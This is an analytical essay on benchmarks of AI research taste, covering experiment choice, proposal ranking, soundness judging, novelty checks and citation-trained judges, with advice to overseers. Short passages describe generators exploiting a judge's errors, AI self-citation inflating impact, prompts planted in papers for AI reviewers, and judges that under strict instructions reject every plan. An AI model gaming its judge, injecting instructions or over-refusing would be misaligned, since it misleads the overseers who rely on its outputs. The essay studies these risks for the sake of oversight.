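Researchers can give an AI system the same problem repeatedly and compare its choices with those of human experts given that problem, whereas nobody can rerun the 1950s to see what gastroenterologists would have found if more of them had worked on bacteria. Several groups made such comparisons in 2026. The models did well when a computer could score their choices within hours. They did much worse when the score came from other researchers' opinions or publications, though some of that gap may be due to flaws in the opinions rather than in the models' choices.

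### Designing experiments on a fixed problem

In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) gave 20 AI models eight open-ended AI research problems, on topics such as choosing training data and making a model resist malicious prompts. They keep these problems secret so that no model can train on the answers, but they published another that they did not use. The published task is to pick 500 million tokens (word fragments) from about 5 billion tokens of raw web text in nine languages, and to train a small model on them that predicts good text in all nine as well as possible. The pool holds 1.47 billion tokens of Chinese and only 12 million of Zulu, but every language counts equally, so the task requires deciding how often to repeat the Zulu pages and how much of the Chinese to discard.

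The model under test described each experiment in words, and a second model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, wrote all the code, ran it and reported the results. Human experts used the same coding model, so differences in score came mainly from the choice of experiments and the interpretation of results. Each attempt could use up to 40 hours of computing on one Nvidia H100 AI chip. After each experiment, the researcher, human or model, saw a score on one set of data, but the final score came from a second, hidden set.

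Jaffe and Sherburn report the results as a compute multiplier. They take a model's attempt and the expert's attempt at the same problem, find the lower of the two final scores, and compare how long each took to reach it:

multiplier = expert's computing hours to reach that score ÷ model's computing hours to reach it

If the expert finishes on some score after 40 hours and the model first reaches that score after 20, the multiplier is 40/20 = 2. If the model finishes lower, on a score that the expert passed after 10 hours, the multiplier is 10/40 = 0.25. Each model made six attempts per problem, and the final figure is a geometric mean over attempts and then problems, so a 2 and a 0.5 cancel out. Jaffe and Sherburn compared the newest models with an older model, Opus 5.0, and then converted the result into human units.

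The human baseline was strong. The 24 experts had recently worked at organisations such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford, and each was paid to spend 4 to 16 hours reading about the topic beforehand. At least two of them attempted each problem, and only the best attempt counted.

Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as the experts, with a 95% interval from 1.15 to 4.37. The interval is wide because there are only eight problems and a model's efficiency multiplier often varies by orders of magnitude between them. An attempt by Opus 5.5 cost $282 on average, while an expert's attempt cost $9,123, most of it salary. Since December 2025, the leading models' multiplier has doubled about every three months. Their final scores, regardless of computing time, have doubled only every 14.6 months, so recent models have improved mostly at reaching good results sooner.

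The hidden test score is a sound ground truth for these problems, but a model can earn a high score without much originality. Jaffe and Sherburn had a model sort 540 submissions by how new their methods were, and found no component that wasn't already in the literature. The human submissions had no new components either, so the result may be due as much to the 40-hour problems as to AI.

The models were weaker at interpreting results. In the attempts that Jaffe and Sherburn reviewed, the best experts first measured how much the score varied when they repeated an experiment, and later ignored any single improvement smaller than that variation. Fable 5.1, another Claude model, rarely repeated an experiment with new random settings, so it could not tell a small improvement from luck.

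Most research problems also come without a score. For four of the problems, Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method and the intermediate scores, and told the models only that a final score existed. Opus 5.0 fell from 1.12 to 0.54 and the older Opus 4.5 from 0.14 to 0.057, although with four problems neither drop is statistically significant. The comparison with experts also puts the models at a disadvantage, because the experts could see their scores. Both models responded by building their own tests. Opus 5.0 often used public data that resembled its guess about the hidden set. Opus 4.5 mostly set aside part of its own training data, and results on that data often predicted the final score badly. An AI scientist that isn't given a measure of progress will invent a proxy, which somebody needs to check.

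TasteVal covers only part of research taste, because Jaffe and Sherburn chose the problems. A model that spends its 40 hours efficiently gets full marks even if nobody needed the question answered. Jaffe and Sherburn also picked only problems that a computer can score in about ten minutes, which excludes those that take a long time to verify.

### Ranking experiments before running them

An AI scientist can propose experiments much faster than it can run them, so it needs a way to decide which to drop. *AI Research Preference Models* (Foster, Al Omari et al., 2026) adds this step to an existing research agent. The original agent takes its best solution so far, writes one variation and runs it. The new version writes 15 variations, a language model compares them in pairs in a knockout tournament, and the agent runs only the winner. In a version that uses more compute, the language model first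 gets about five minutes on a chip to try cut-down versions of the candidates.

They tested both versions on 20 machine-learning tasks, with 24 hours for each attempt. On their scale, 0 is the worst result any agent obtained and 1 is the best published result. The average rose from 0.684 without ranking to 0.711 with ranking alone and 0.729 with pilot runs. Running all 15 variations every time and keeping the best would have given 0.748, so the pilot runs achieved about 70% of the possible gain. Both versions reached the original agent's 24-hour score in roughly 15 hours. The advantage on any one task is small. A ranked run beat an unranked run about 59% of the time, and the 95% interval barely excludes 50%.

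Pilot runs helped more than extra thought did. Foster and colleagues also collected 1,000 pairs of candidates from earlier runs and asked models which candidate in each pair had turned out better. Models that only read the candidates were right 65 to 67% of the time, and a combination of three leading models reached 69%. Accuracy was 79% with five minutes of pilot experiments and 84% with four hours. Pilot results were misleading when the cut-down version left out something the method relied on, such as a schedule for adjusting the learning rate. Palmer's stain had the same weakness, since it could not show what he was looking for.

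In that test, the candidate that "turned out better" is the one whose descendants, the solutions that the agent later built on it, reached the highest score. But the agent that produced the data always built on whatever was scoring best at the time. Candidates that started well therefore got more descendants and more chances to reach a high score, a bias that Foster and colleagues acknowledge. As a result, a model can do well on the test by choosing candidates that look strong immediately. A candidate that starts slowly counts as a bad idea because the agent never developed it, much as the bacterial hypothesis looked unproductive in 1955 because hardly anyone was working on it.

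Biologists wait longer for results than machine-learning researchers do. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) describes Bio-Probe, an internal OpenAI test in which a model estimates the probability that an experiment supports a given hypothesis. Seven academics supplied 21 unpublished experimental results for the test, so the model cannot have read the answers. But 21 is a small sample. If each result settled one yes-or-no question, someone tossing a coin would get 14 or more right about one time in ten.

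### Predicting which proposal researchers prefer

A proposal for a months-long project can't be scored this way unless somebody carries it out. TASTE, a benchmark by Baig and colleagues, uses the preferences of experienced researchers instead. It covers AI safety, where many projects concern systems that do not exist yet.

The study started with 93 proposals that researchers at Anthropic, Redwood Research and the UK's AI Security Institute had written for a four-month fellowship. Claude Opus 4.6 read each proposal and inferred a question that might have led to it. One question was what research would help a team whose defences score well against known attacks but fail against new ones in real use. The same model then wrote dozens of new proposals for each question. Several rounds of filtering left 135 proposals, three for each of 45 questions.

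Ten safety researchers, with between six months and four years of experience, then rated the proposals from 1 to 5 and stated their confidence as weak, medium or strong. Four researchers rated the proposals for each question, at first alone. They then split into two pairs, and each pair talked through its disagreements and revised its scores. Since the pairs did not talk to each other, Baig and colleagues could check how often a researcher's preference matched those of the other pair:

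| Confidence of the researcher | Agreement before discussion | Agreement after discussion |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | 56% | 46% |
| Medium | 49% | 42% |
| Strong | 59% | 68% |
| All | 53% | 49% |

Before any filtering, experienced researchers choosing between two proposals agreed with each other hardly more often than the 50% expected by chance. Discussion did not increase agreement overall. Agreement rose to 68% only among researchers who said after the discussion that they were strongly confident, and that figure is based on 65 comparisons.

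The recordings of the discussions help to explain this. In 17% of disagreements one researcher had misread the proposal, and in 9% one did not know of relevant earlier work. More careful reading would not have settled the 23% in which the researchers had different expectations about facts, such as how well a technique would carry over to new cases, or the 21% in which they weighed importance, novelty and feasibility differently.

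For the final benchmark, Baig and colleagues kept pairs of proposals that one strongly confident researcher had scored at least two points apart. They allowed pairs from different questions, to have many more to choose from, and let no proposal appear more than ten times. That left 92 pairs from 50 proposals. They estimated that other researchers agreed with the confident researcher's preference 77% of the time. The estimate combines scores from different people, because no other researcher had scored both proposals in most pairs from different questions. On the 50 pairs where another researcher had scored both, agreement was 83%.

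The best of the 19 models, Claude Fable 5, picked the preferred proposal 60% of the time. Whether that beats guessing is a matter of arithmetic. For a model that guesses, the standard error of its score over 92 pairs, meaning the typical distance from 50% that luck produces, is

√(0.5 × 0.5 ÷ 92) ≈ 0.052, or 5.2 percentage points.

Fable 5's score of 60% is about 1.9 standard errors above the 50% expected from guessing. A single guesser would score that high about 3% of the time, but if 19 guessers took the test independently, the best of them would reach 60% about 40% of the time. The 19 models make similar mistakes, so they amount to fewer than 19 independent tries. But the 92 pairs share proposals, so they carry less information than the standard error calculation assumes. Fable 5's shortfall against the human score of 77% is better established, at around 2.5 standard errors by a similar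 calculation.

Some results suggest that Fable 5 was doing more than guessing. Its score rose from 48% to 60% when it had more room to reason, and by a similar amount when it had to score proposals one at a time. It reached 69% on the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions. If the 60% and 69% come from the same runs, it got only about 4 of the 18 same-question pairs right. On those pairs, the models tended to prefer whichever proposal answered the question more directly, although the instructions warned against this. Removing the question raised their scores on the same pairs by 17 points. The researchers picked out these small groups after seeing the data, so the results are more useful for deciding what to test next than as evidence of skill.

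Baig and colleagues point out that Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance, although they were among the best models on general tests of agents.

Critics of the benchmark object that neither the researchers nor the models had a fair chance. The researchers spent about six minutes alone on each proposal and four more discussing it. The models produced a few thousand tokens at most and could not look anything up or argue with a colleague. The benchmark therefore compares a model working alone with researchers who have talked in pairs, which is a harder standard than the term "human performance" suggests. A longer test with search tools might raise both scores, but nobody knows which would rise more.

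A more serious objection is that nobody carried out the proposals. When a model disagrees with the researchers, the benchmark counts that as an error, even though the model may have noticed something they missed. Filtering for pairs on which researchers agree makes this worse in one respect, because it preserves their shared mistakes along with their shared knowledge. A model could also score highly by predicting the researchers' preferences without judging the research. When Baig and colleagues showed models some of the researchers' earlier preferences, the models often looked for the techniques that particular researchers liked.

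### Rejecting unsound plans

Whether a plan can test its own hypothesis is a narrower question than whether it is worth doing, and experts might agree on it more often. For *SoundnessBench*, Ho, Liu and colleagues (2026) took 1,099 papers submitted to ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference, and had a model remove the results, leaving the hypothesis and the planned experiments. They called a plan sound if reviewers had given the paper high marks for soundness and unsound if the marks were low. They left out papers whose marks were middling or whose reviewers disagreed.

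Twelve language models then judged the plans. On average they approved 92% of the sound plans and 74% of the unsound ones. If half of incoming plans are sound, filtering them this way would raise the share of sound plans only to about 55%.

When told to reject any plan that wasn't clearly strong, the models went from approving too many unsound plans to rejecting too many sound ones. They approved only 20% of the unsound plans, but also only 36% of the sound ones. GPT-5.4, the best judge under the ordinary instructions, rejected every plan under the strict ones. Claude Opus 4.6 improved, rejecting 72% of unsound plans and approving 66% of sound ones. An overseer who sees only one verdict can't tell how much it depends on the plan and how much on the wording of the instructions.

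The reviewers' marks are an imperfect measure of whether a plan was sound, because reviewers saw the finished papers. A sensible plan that produced a muddled paper could get low marks, and a model's approval of it would be wrongly counted as an error. To check for this, Ho and colleagues had 12 machine-learning researchers judge 327 of the plans without seeing any results. The models still approved 65% of the plans these researchers judged unsound. All twelve models date from early 2026 or before, and later ones may be stricter. Their strictness would also need to come from finding flaws in experiments, because a model could instead learn to recognise the style of papers that reviewers like.

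### Matching what the field did next

Another way to score AI systems' choices is to wait and see what researchers work on. *IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) gave AI agents the literature of four areas of computer science up to the end of 2025 and had them write more than 90,000 research proposals. It then compared the proposals with papers published in those areas between January and August 2026.

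The comparison covers both citations and ideas. Citation overlap is the number of sources that a proposal and a paper share, divided by the number of different sources the two cite between them. If a proposal cites 20 works, a paper cites 30, and 5 are the same, the overlap is 5/45, or 11%. For ideas, a language model checks whether the two share a type of contribution, a problem, a motivation, an approach and a research plan. Rare matches count for more, so a shared research plan adds much more to the score than a shared type of contribution. The standard is the overlap among the human papers, measured the same way. It is low, since human papers covered only 10 to 14% of each other's ideas by this measure.

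The agents reached 26% of the human level on citations and 18% on ideas. They often found the problems people were working on, but seldom the specific approach. Giving them a map of the field or making the group of agents up to 17 times larger hardly narrowed the gap. Experts who did not know which texts came from AI rated the proposals below the human papers, especially on chance of success. They gave the lowest ratings to proposals that matched no human paper.

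Part of the gap has causes other than taste. The human authors could read everything that appeared during 2026, and many had probably begun their projects before the year started. People limited to the 2025 literature would presumably also fall short of the human level. The models included lightweight ones such as Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, which are well behind the strongest systems of late 2026.

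A bigger problem is that agents can score well on this measure by following the field. Suppose someone had tested agents on ulcer research, giving them the literature up to 1943 and comparing their proposals with the next ten years of work. An agent that proposed more work on acid would have matched most of what followed, while one that proposed staining stomach samples with silver would have matched almost nothing. Zhong and colleagues tried to guard against this by having experts rate the unmatched proposals, but gastroenterologists in 1943 would probably have rated the silver stain poorly too.

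The variety of the proposals matters to an overseer, and it can be measured without knowing who turned out to be right. By Zhong and colleagues' measure, 84 to 88% of the content of a human paper's idea differed from that of its nearest neighbours. When agents running on Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite chose freely, the figure was 13 to 19%. A thousand such agents would mostly propose the same few projects. Assigning each agent a topic and letting it see the others' work raised the figure to between 52 and 63%, but the share of human ideas that the proposals covered rose by less than one percentage point.

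### Better designs for less valuable questions

Political scientists may not agree on what makes a good research question. In *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?*, Hall and Myers (2026) asked 19 models from OpenAI and Anthropic to propose studies of cause and effect in American politics. They gave the models summaries of 22 papers by the political economist Jim Snyder, Hall's doctoral advisor, as examples of good taste. Doctoral students and AI graders then compared the proposals with condensed versions of Snyder's highly cited papers, without knowing which was which. They judged separately which design would answer its question more convincingly and which question would teach more.

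On design, GPT-4 beat Snyder only 9% of the time. This was mostly because early models compared states that had adopted a policy with states that had not, which cannot separate the policy's effect from other differences between the states. Nearly all the leading models released from January 2026 onwards beat him more often than not. They had learned to look for natural experiments, in which an accident of law or history leads to similar people or places being treated differently. The graders still found most of the models' questions substantially less valuable than his.

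Snyder wrote many of those papers decades ago, when standards for such designs were lower, and he had to use data that existed. A model can win the comparison with an elegant design that needs unavailable data or relies on a historical event that wasn't as accidental as the design assumes. Graders reading a short summary would have trouble noticing either problem.

The human graders did not consistently agree on which questions were better, so an overseer who trained a model on their grades would mostly be training it on noise. Hall and Myers suggest that the models may be unable to tell what matters, or that questions in this field may have no stable quality for a model to learn. Their data cannot distinguish between these explanations.

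### What an overseer can delegate

An overseer can reasonably let an AI scientist decide which experiments to run on a problem that people have chosen, if a trustworthy score is available quickly and the system cannot see or alter the final test. In *Hillclimbing AISafetyResearchBench*, frmsaul (2026) argues that tasks with an easily checked number suit even AI systems that nobody fully trusts, but that people still have to decide which numbers are worth raising. TasteVal supports the first claim. It also suggests that the overseer should require the system to repeat an experiment before claiming a small improvement, since the models seldom did so unprompted.

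Dropping experiments needs more caution than choosing them, because a wrongly dropped experiment produces no result that could reveal the mistake. The overseer can check for such mistakes by having the system run one randomly chosen reject for every twenty experiments it selects. This raises the computing bill by about 5%, assuming the experiments cost the same, and after a few hundred experiments it gives the overseer some measure of how good the rejects are. In longer lines of work, a sampled reject needs a few rounds of development before anyone scores it, or the test will repeat the bias towards ideas that do well early.

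For now, people should decide whether to approve or reject whole proposals. A model can still help by naming a specific fault, such as test data that has leaked into training, because a person can check for it. If one of the models that Ho and colleagues tested simply calls a proposal "sound", that is very weak evidence that it is.

The choice of problem should stay with people too, although there is little evidence that they are good at it. Ten safety researchers agreed with one another barely more often than chance before anyone filtered their answers. But people who disagree will work on different problems, so one of them may be working on the right one. Many copies of one model tend to choose the same few projects, so an overseer who lets AI scientists propose their own problems should assign them different topics and count the distinct approaches they propose.

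## Judging significance before the field has judged

Once researchers have a result, someone has to decide how much it matters. Editors do this when they choose what to publish, and overseers do it when an AI scientist produces fifty results and people have time to study only five. They can read the work and hear colleagues' first reactions, but they don't yet know what later researchers will do with it. In October 2026 mathematicians had to make hundreds of these judgements at once.

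### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

On 6 October OpenAI released 722 manuscripts on 372 open problems. An unreleased model had written them after the company gave it about 4,000 problems, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026). Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) report in *On mass-produced math* that OpenAI counted 63% of the 372 problems as fully solved and another 27% as solved in special cases. About 42% came with a complete proof in Lean. Within four days OpenAI had withdrawn three manuscripts and repaired fourteen, and people still had to compare the formal statements with the original problems. The checking was a lot of work, but everyone knew what would settle whether a problem had been solved.

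There was no such procedure for judging importance. Leech and colleagues separately judged the significance, originality and practical use of individual results, and whether others could build on them. One result concerns the Riemann zeta function, whose nontrivial zeros govern the spacing of the prime numbers. The Riemann hypothesis is that these zeros all have real part 1/2. The model proved that none has a real part above 7/8, where nobody had previously proved any bound below 1. Leech and colleagues call this unprecedented, but they tentatively rate its originality as low because the proof mainly combines two existing methods. They also see no practical use for the result. Four other papers in the release already cite it.

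Several of the mathematicians who sent comments to Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026) judged significance by how much they had already cared about a problem. Henry Wilton counted more than a dozen problems that mattered a lot to him, though he had not yet read any of the proofs in detail and expected that to take months. Xiaolei Wu found almost all the major open problems of group theory on the list. He also noticed people insisting that the solved problems in their own fields had never been very important. Without a record from before 6 October, nobody can tell whether those people had always thought so.

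Alex Kontorovich of Rutgers University said one proof would have earned a human "an instant Fields Medal", as The Straits Times' *‘Breathtaking’, ‘devastating’* (2026) reported. His remark reflects how hard the proof would have been for a person, but difficulty for people is a weaker guide to importance now that a machine can produce such proofs in hours.

In *The Mathocalypse*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) said he knew of no direct practical use for any of the results. He expected some to become useful if and when mathematicians understood the ideas, which could take a while. His wife, the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, had worked for years towards a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which implies that many optimisation problems are hard to solve even approximately. Aaronson writes that she found the model's proof impossible to read without AI help. She also noticed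 that the release proved the conjecture's main consequences without using the conjecture. Much of the conjecture's importance had come from those consequences, so its proof mattered less than it would have on its own.

### Verdicts that soon went out of date

On 20 November, the proof of the Riemann hypothesis showed that all of those zeros lie on the critical line. The October theorem about 7/8 thus became a special case within 45 days, although its methods may still be useful.

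Another October result became more important in November. Multiplying two tables of *n* × *n* numbers takes roughly *n*^ω steps when *n* is large. The school method gives ω = 3, and researchers have been finding faster methods since the late 1960s. In October OpenAI proved that ω is at most 9/4. Many experts believed that the true value was 2, which would have made this one more step in a long series. On 24 November OpenAI proved that ω cannot be lower than 9/4, so the October result is the last in the series. Aaronson writes in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT* (2026) that he had never expected a proof of any lower bound above 2 to be much easier than settling P versus NP, the most famous open problem in his field.

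In both cases, the value of a result depended on what else was about to become known. Usually that takes far longer. Ke, Ferrara and colleagues (2015), in *Defining and Identifying Sleeping Beauties in Science*, measured delayed recognition in 22 million papers from more than a century. For each paper they drew a straight line from its citations in the year of publication to its citations in its best year. They then added up how far the paper fell below that line each year:

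B = Σ (ℓₜ − cₜ) / max(1, cₜ)

Here cₜ is the number of citations in year *t* and ℓₜ is the height of the line. If a paper gets no citations for its first ten years and then peaks at 20 in year 10, the line rises by 2 a year, so B = 0 + 2 + 4 + … + 18 = 90. A paper whose citations climb steadily to the same peak gets 0.

Ke and colleagues found that papers' scores for delayed recognition form a continuous range, with no gap between ordinary papers and late bloomers. The 1935 paper by Einstein, Podolsky and Rosen on what physicists now call entanglement did not begin to attract large numbers of citations until the 1990s. Many late bloomers became important outside the discipline that first published them, so the specialists who can best check such a paper may be poor at predicting who will need it.

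### How well reviewers predict

Reviewers of the same manuscript often disagree about it. Researchers measure their agreement with a statistic called kappa:

κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. *LLMs learn scientific taste from institutional traces across the social sciences* (Gong, Li and Zhou, 2026) cites an average kappa of 0.17 across 48 earlier studies. If two referees each recommend half of the manuscripts they see, they will agree on 50% by chance, and a kappa of 0.17 means they agree on about 58%. That is close to the level of agreement among the safety researchers in TASTE.

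Noisy referees can still be right on average. In *Measuring the Effectiveness of Scientific Gatekeeping*, Siler, Lee and Bero (2015) followed 1,008 manuscripts submitted to three leading medical journals, 808 of which were eventually published. Manuscripts that reviewers scored lower later received fewer citations. But the three journals had rejected all 14 of the most cited articles, 12 of them without sending them to a reviewer. These articles became the most cited without the extra citations that publication in a famous journal tends to bring.

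Studies of grants show something similar. Li and Agha (2015), in *Big Names or Big Ideas*, examined more than 130,000 grants from the US National Institutes of Health. Among funded grants, a score one standard deviation worse was associated with 15% fewer citations. Fang, Bowen and Casadevall (2016) then looked only at the 102,740 grants that had scored in the best fifth, and found that scores within that range poorly predicted which grants would be productive. Funders often have to choose within that range, because at times they can pay for only about one application in ten. Neither study could measure what the rejected applicants would have produced with the money.

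Reviewers therefore seem able to separate weak work from solid work, but they have much more trouble picking out the best of the solid work, where a judgement of significance is most useful.

### Training a judge on citations

Training an AI judge requires many examples with known answers, and citation records supply them without anyone recruiting reviewers. In *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste*, Tong, Li and colleagues (2026) started with 2.1 million papers from 2024 and earlier and formed 720,341 pairs. Each pair contained two papers from the same field and period, one with significantly more citations than the other. A language model read both titles and abstracts, reasoned in writing, and named the paper it predicted would have more citations. It received a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one.

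The model answered each question several times, and training made an answer more or less likely according to its advantage:

advantage = (reward − average reward) / standard deviation of the rewards

If six of eight answers are right, the average is 0.75 and the standard deviation about 0.43. Each right answer then has an advantage of about +0.58 and each wrong one about −1.73. When all eight are right, every advantage is zero, so that pair does not change the model.

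Training raised the score of a model with 30 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it) from 69.7% to 82.7% on 1,000 test pairs. On 904 pairs of papers from 2025, after the end of the training data, its score rose from 71.7% to 83.1%. Tong and colleagues asked about every pair twice, once in each order, and counted an answer only if the model chose correctly both times, so random guessing would score 25% rather than 50%.

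GPT-5.4, a general model without this training, scored 81.6% on the main test. With 1,000 pairs, a one-point difference could easily be due to chance. The training seems to have given a small model roughly the skill that a large one already had, though GPT-5.4 may have read about some of the test papers' success. The pairs were also fairly easy, because Tong and colleagues left out papers with similar citation counts. Editors spend much of their time on close decisions.

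The trained model also predicted other measures of reception well. It picked the paper with the higher review score in 88.5% of pairs of conference submissions, and the paper with more online attention in 86.3% of another set of pairs. Tong and colleagues take this as evidence that the model has learned something general about scientific value, but it could equally have learned what attracts attention. Differences in topic or author alone seem unlikely to explain the results, because training still raised accuracy by 8 to 12 percentage points when the two papers shared a topic or a linked author.

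Tong and colleagues next used a smaller version of the judge to train a model that proposes ideas. The model reads a highly cited paper and writes several follow-up ideas, and the judge compares every pair. An idea's reward is the share of its comparisons that it wins. With five ideas, for example, one that beats three of the other four gets 0.75.

After training, the generator's ideas beat those of its untrained version 81.5% of the time, by majority vote of three other language models. Tong and colleagues acknowledge as a limitation that nobody carried out any of the ideas. When they repeated the training with a judge that had not been trained on citations, the generator still won 73.0% of the time. Two equal generators would each win half the time, so most of the improvement did not depend on the citation data.

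### Training a judge on journal tiers

Gong and colleagues object that citations arrive years after an editor's decision and depend partly on where a paper appears and whom its authors know. They trained their models on editors' decisions instead, using which journal accepted each paper.

Experts sorted the journals of eight social sciences into four tiers: exceptional, strong, fair and limited. Gong and colleagues reduced each article to a short pitch containing its research question and theoretical framing, without the methods, results, authors or journal. They trained small language models to predict the journal's tier from the pitch. For management research, they trained on 4,479 examples and tested on 120 newer articles, 30 from each tier. They also gave the test to journal editors and editorial board members, junior researchers and 11 leading general-purpose models.

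| Judge of the management pitches | Correct tier |
|---|---|
| Best specially trained model | 59.2% |
| 48 editors and board members, majority vote | 41.6% |
| 174 junior researchers, majority vote | 40.8% |
| Average editor or board member alone | 36.2% |
| Average of 11 leading general models | 31.1% |
| Guessing | 25% |

The majority votes exclude ties, which occurred on 31 of the 120 pitches among the editors and board members. Their kappa was only 0.047, but they agreed more on the rough order of the pitches than on the exact tiers. Many seem to have roughly agreed on which ideas were stronger but drawn the boundaries between tiers in different places.

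The general models had trouble with the boundaries between tiers too. Six of the 11 never placed an article in the lowest tier. When asked which of two pitches came from the better journal, GPT-5.2 without special training was right 78.7% of the time, and a specially trained GPT-4.1 was right 84.3% of the time. That gap is much smaller than the one in the table, so much of what the models learned from special training was probably where management researchers set the boundaries. The editors had no comparable chance to learn this, since each rated eight pitches without feedback.

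Across the eight fields, the best trained model's accuracy ranged from 55.0% in public administration to 85.5% in psychology. The maximum achievable accuracy is unknown. A good question may end up in a minor journal because the study was poorly executed, so even a perfect judge of questions would get some journal tiers wrong.

### A field's blind spots

Citations and journal tiers record how a field received work, so a model trained on them also learns the field's blind spots. A model trained on citations in 1950 to judge papers would probably have been rewarded for ranking a paper on stomach acid above Freedberg and Barron's report of stomach bacteria.

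Tong and colleagues recognise that some papers get few citations at first and become influential later. Gong and colleagues warn that their models may inherit a bias towards incremental work and dominant schools of thought. In response, they propose triage rather than replacing reviewers. The model would handle the cases where its confidence is high, and people would spend their time on the rest. That confidence is a useful guide, since the trained models were right 94.6% of the time on average in the tenth of cases where it was highest. Human reviewers share their field's blind spots, and their individual judgements add a good deal of noise that a model can average out.

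This is a reasonable case for using such a model on routine submissions. But the model's confidence reflects how closely a pitch resembles earlier successes or failures. It might well have confidently rejected a 1950 proposal to look for stomach bacteria, and under triage no person would have read it. An editor can reduce this risk by using high marks to speed papers up but not rejecting papers on low marks alone, and by reading a random sample of the model's confident rejections.

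Longer citation records would correct some of the labels, but a judge that learns only from fifteen-year outcomes has no examples less than fifteen years old, and standards change in the meantime. Gong and colleagues trained one model on management articles from 2015 to 2020 and tested it on articles from after June 2025. It reached 46.7%, while the same type of model with recent examples reached 58.3%. It also called about 50% too many articles exceptional.

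### When the proxy becomes a target

A proxy that works for sorting existing papers can fail once someone optimises for it, and selection alone causes part of this failure. Suppose a judge's score for an idea is the idea's true quality plus an unrelated error, each with a standard deviation of 1. On average, the best-scoring of ten ideas will have a quality of about 1.1, and its score will overstate that quality by another 1.1. With a thousand ideas, both figures rise to about 2.3. Choosing from more ideas still helps here, but it also makes the overseer overestimate the winner by more.

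Training makes matters worse because the generator can learn to exploit the judge's errors as well as to improve its ideas. Tong and colleagues' judge reads titles and abstracts, so their generator can earn more reward by writing abstracts that resemble those of highly cited papers, even if the ideas behind them do not improve. People respond to such incentives too. Retraction Watch's *‘Give this paper a good review’* reported that prompts addressed to AI reviewers had appeared in published papers.

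Citations become easier to inflate when AI systems write much of the literature. Leech and colleagues list the zeta theorem's four citations from the same release as evidence that it enables further work, and they may be right. But an AI scientist that can write a paper in a few hours can also quickly produce many more that cite its earlier work.

Journal tiers have a slower version of this problem. Gong and colleagues expect their models to need regular retraining on recent decisions. If journals use the models for triage, those decisions will partly reflect the models' ratings. A topic that a model rates low will then appear less often in good journals, and the next model will be trained to associate the topic with poor ones.

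### Checking whether an idea is new

Novelty is only one part of significance, since a new idea can be trivial, but it looks easier to check. A system can search the literature to see whether anyone has had the idea before. Most AI scientists that generate ideas run this check to decide which ideas are worth computing time.

Measures of novelty are hard to test. Liu and Zhai (2026), in *An Axiomatic Benchmark for Evaluation of Scientific Novelty Metrics*, point out that researchers have usually validated them against citations or review scores, which reflect much besides novelty. *NovBench* (2026) compared language models on judging the novelty of papers and found that the models had only a limited understanding of it.

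In *Do AI Scientists Know What's New?*, Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) used publication dates instead. They had a model rewrite 95 recent papers as 380 disguised proposals and put each original among the earlier work available to the check. A good check should reject the disguised copy, then pass it once the original is removed. They also had a model generate follow-ups to known papers. They kept 400 ideas that contained something researchers published only afterwards, and a check should pass these too.

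| Novelty check | Disguised copies rejected (of 380) | Rejected with the original removed (of 380) | Later-published ideas rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filter by Si and colleagues | 380 | 359 | 96.0% |
| ResearchAgent | 338 | 260 | 98.5% |
| AI Scientist v1 | 380 | 91 | 51.8% |
| AI-Scientist-v2 | 362 | 117 | 39.2% |
| CoI-Agent | 368 | 31 | 3.8% |
| ARC | 85 | 0 | 0% |
| ScholarEval | 0 | 0 | 0% |
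| ClaimNov | 367 | 18 | 1.5% |

Si and colleagues' filter caught every copy because it rejected nearly everything. ScholarEval rejected nothing, although Liu and colleagues had to choose its pass mark themselves, as they did for ResearchAgent and AI-Scientist-v2.

Liu and colleagues built ClaimNov, which breaks a proposal into one to four claims. For each claim, it finds the most similar claims in earlier papers and rates from 1 to 5 how fully they cover it. A stronger model then reads all the matches and decides whether the proposal as a whole is new. Without the matched claims, the same model wrongly rejected 11.8% of ideas that were later published. A stricter rule, which failed any proposal with a central claim that was already covered, wrongly rejected 56.8%. Most good research reuses something, so rejecting every proposal that overlaps with earlier work will discard a lot of good research.

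The same model generated the test proposals, disguised the papers and served as the judge in nearly all the checks, which may have made some of the results look better than they should. The test also covers only AI research, and it uses only ideas that other people published within months. Many of these were probably obvious next steps, and an unpopular idea that nobody takes up for forty years would be left out.

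### Keeping a record for two, five and fifteen years

An overseer can't know today whether a result is significant, but she can write down a judgement that can be checked against later evidence. She should write it before she hears what others think. In Epoch AI's *FrontierMath* benchmark of unsolved problems, contributing mathematicians rated each problem from moderately interesting to a major breakthrough while it was still open. If a machine solves one of these problems, nobody can revise the rating afterwards without others noticing.

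The judgement has to name events that someone can check. For the proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, an entry from December 2026 might look like this, with probabilities that are only for illustration:

| Check in | Event | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| December 2028 | Two groups outside OpenAI have used the proof's new method to solve another problem | 60% |
| December 2031 | A graduate textbook teaches a proof based on this one | 40% |
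| December 2041 | Researchers outside theoretical computer science rely on the method | 10% |

When a date arrives, someone who did not write the entry decides whether the event has happened. The score is the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. If the 2028 event happens, the entry scores (0.6 − 1)² = 0.16, and if not, 0.36. Lower is better, and someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25 every time. One entry proves very little, but with a hundred, the overseer can check whether the events she called 60% likely happened about 60% of the time. She can also compare her scores with those of an AI judge that forecast from the same evidence. *Proof of Time* describes a way to keep that evidence fixed, by giving models a snapshot of the literature from before a cutoff date and scoring their forecasts later.

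The events should concern use of the result, because a citation may be only a courtesy. A reader can take ten citing papers at random and count how many have conclusions that would fail without the result. Papers by the AI system that produced the result should not count. The entry also needs a separate outcome for work superseded by a stronger result. Otherwise, in 2028, the October theorem about the zeta function would look the same as a theorem that nobody ever wanted.

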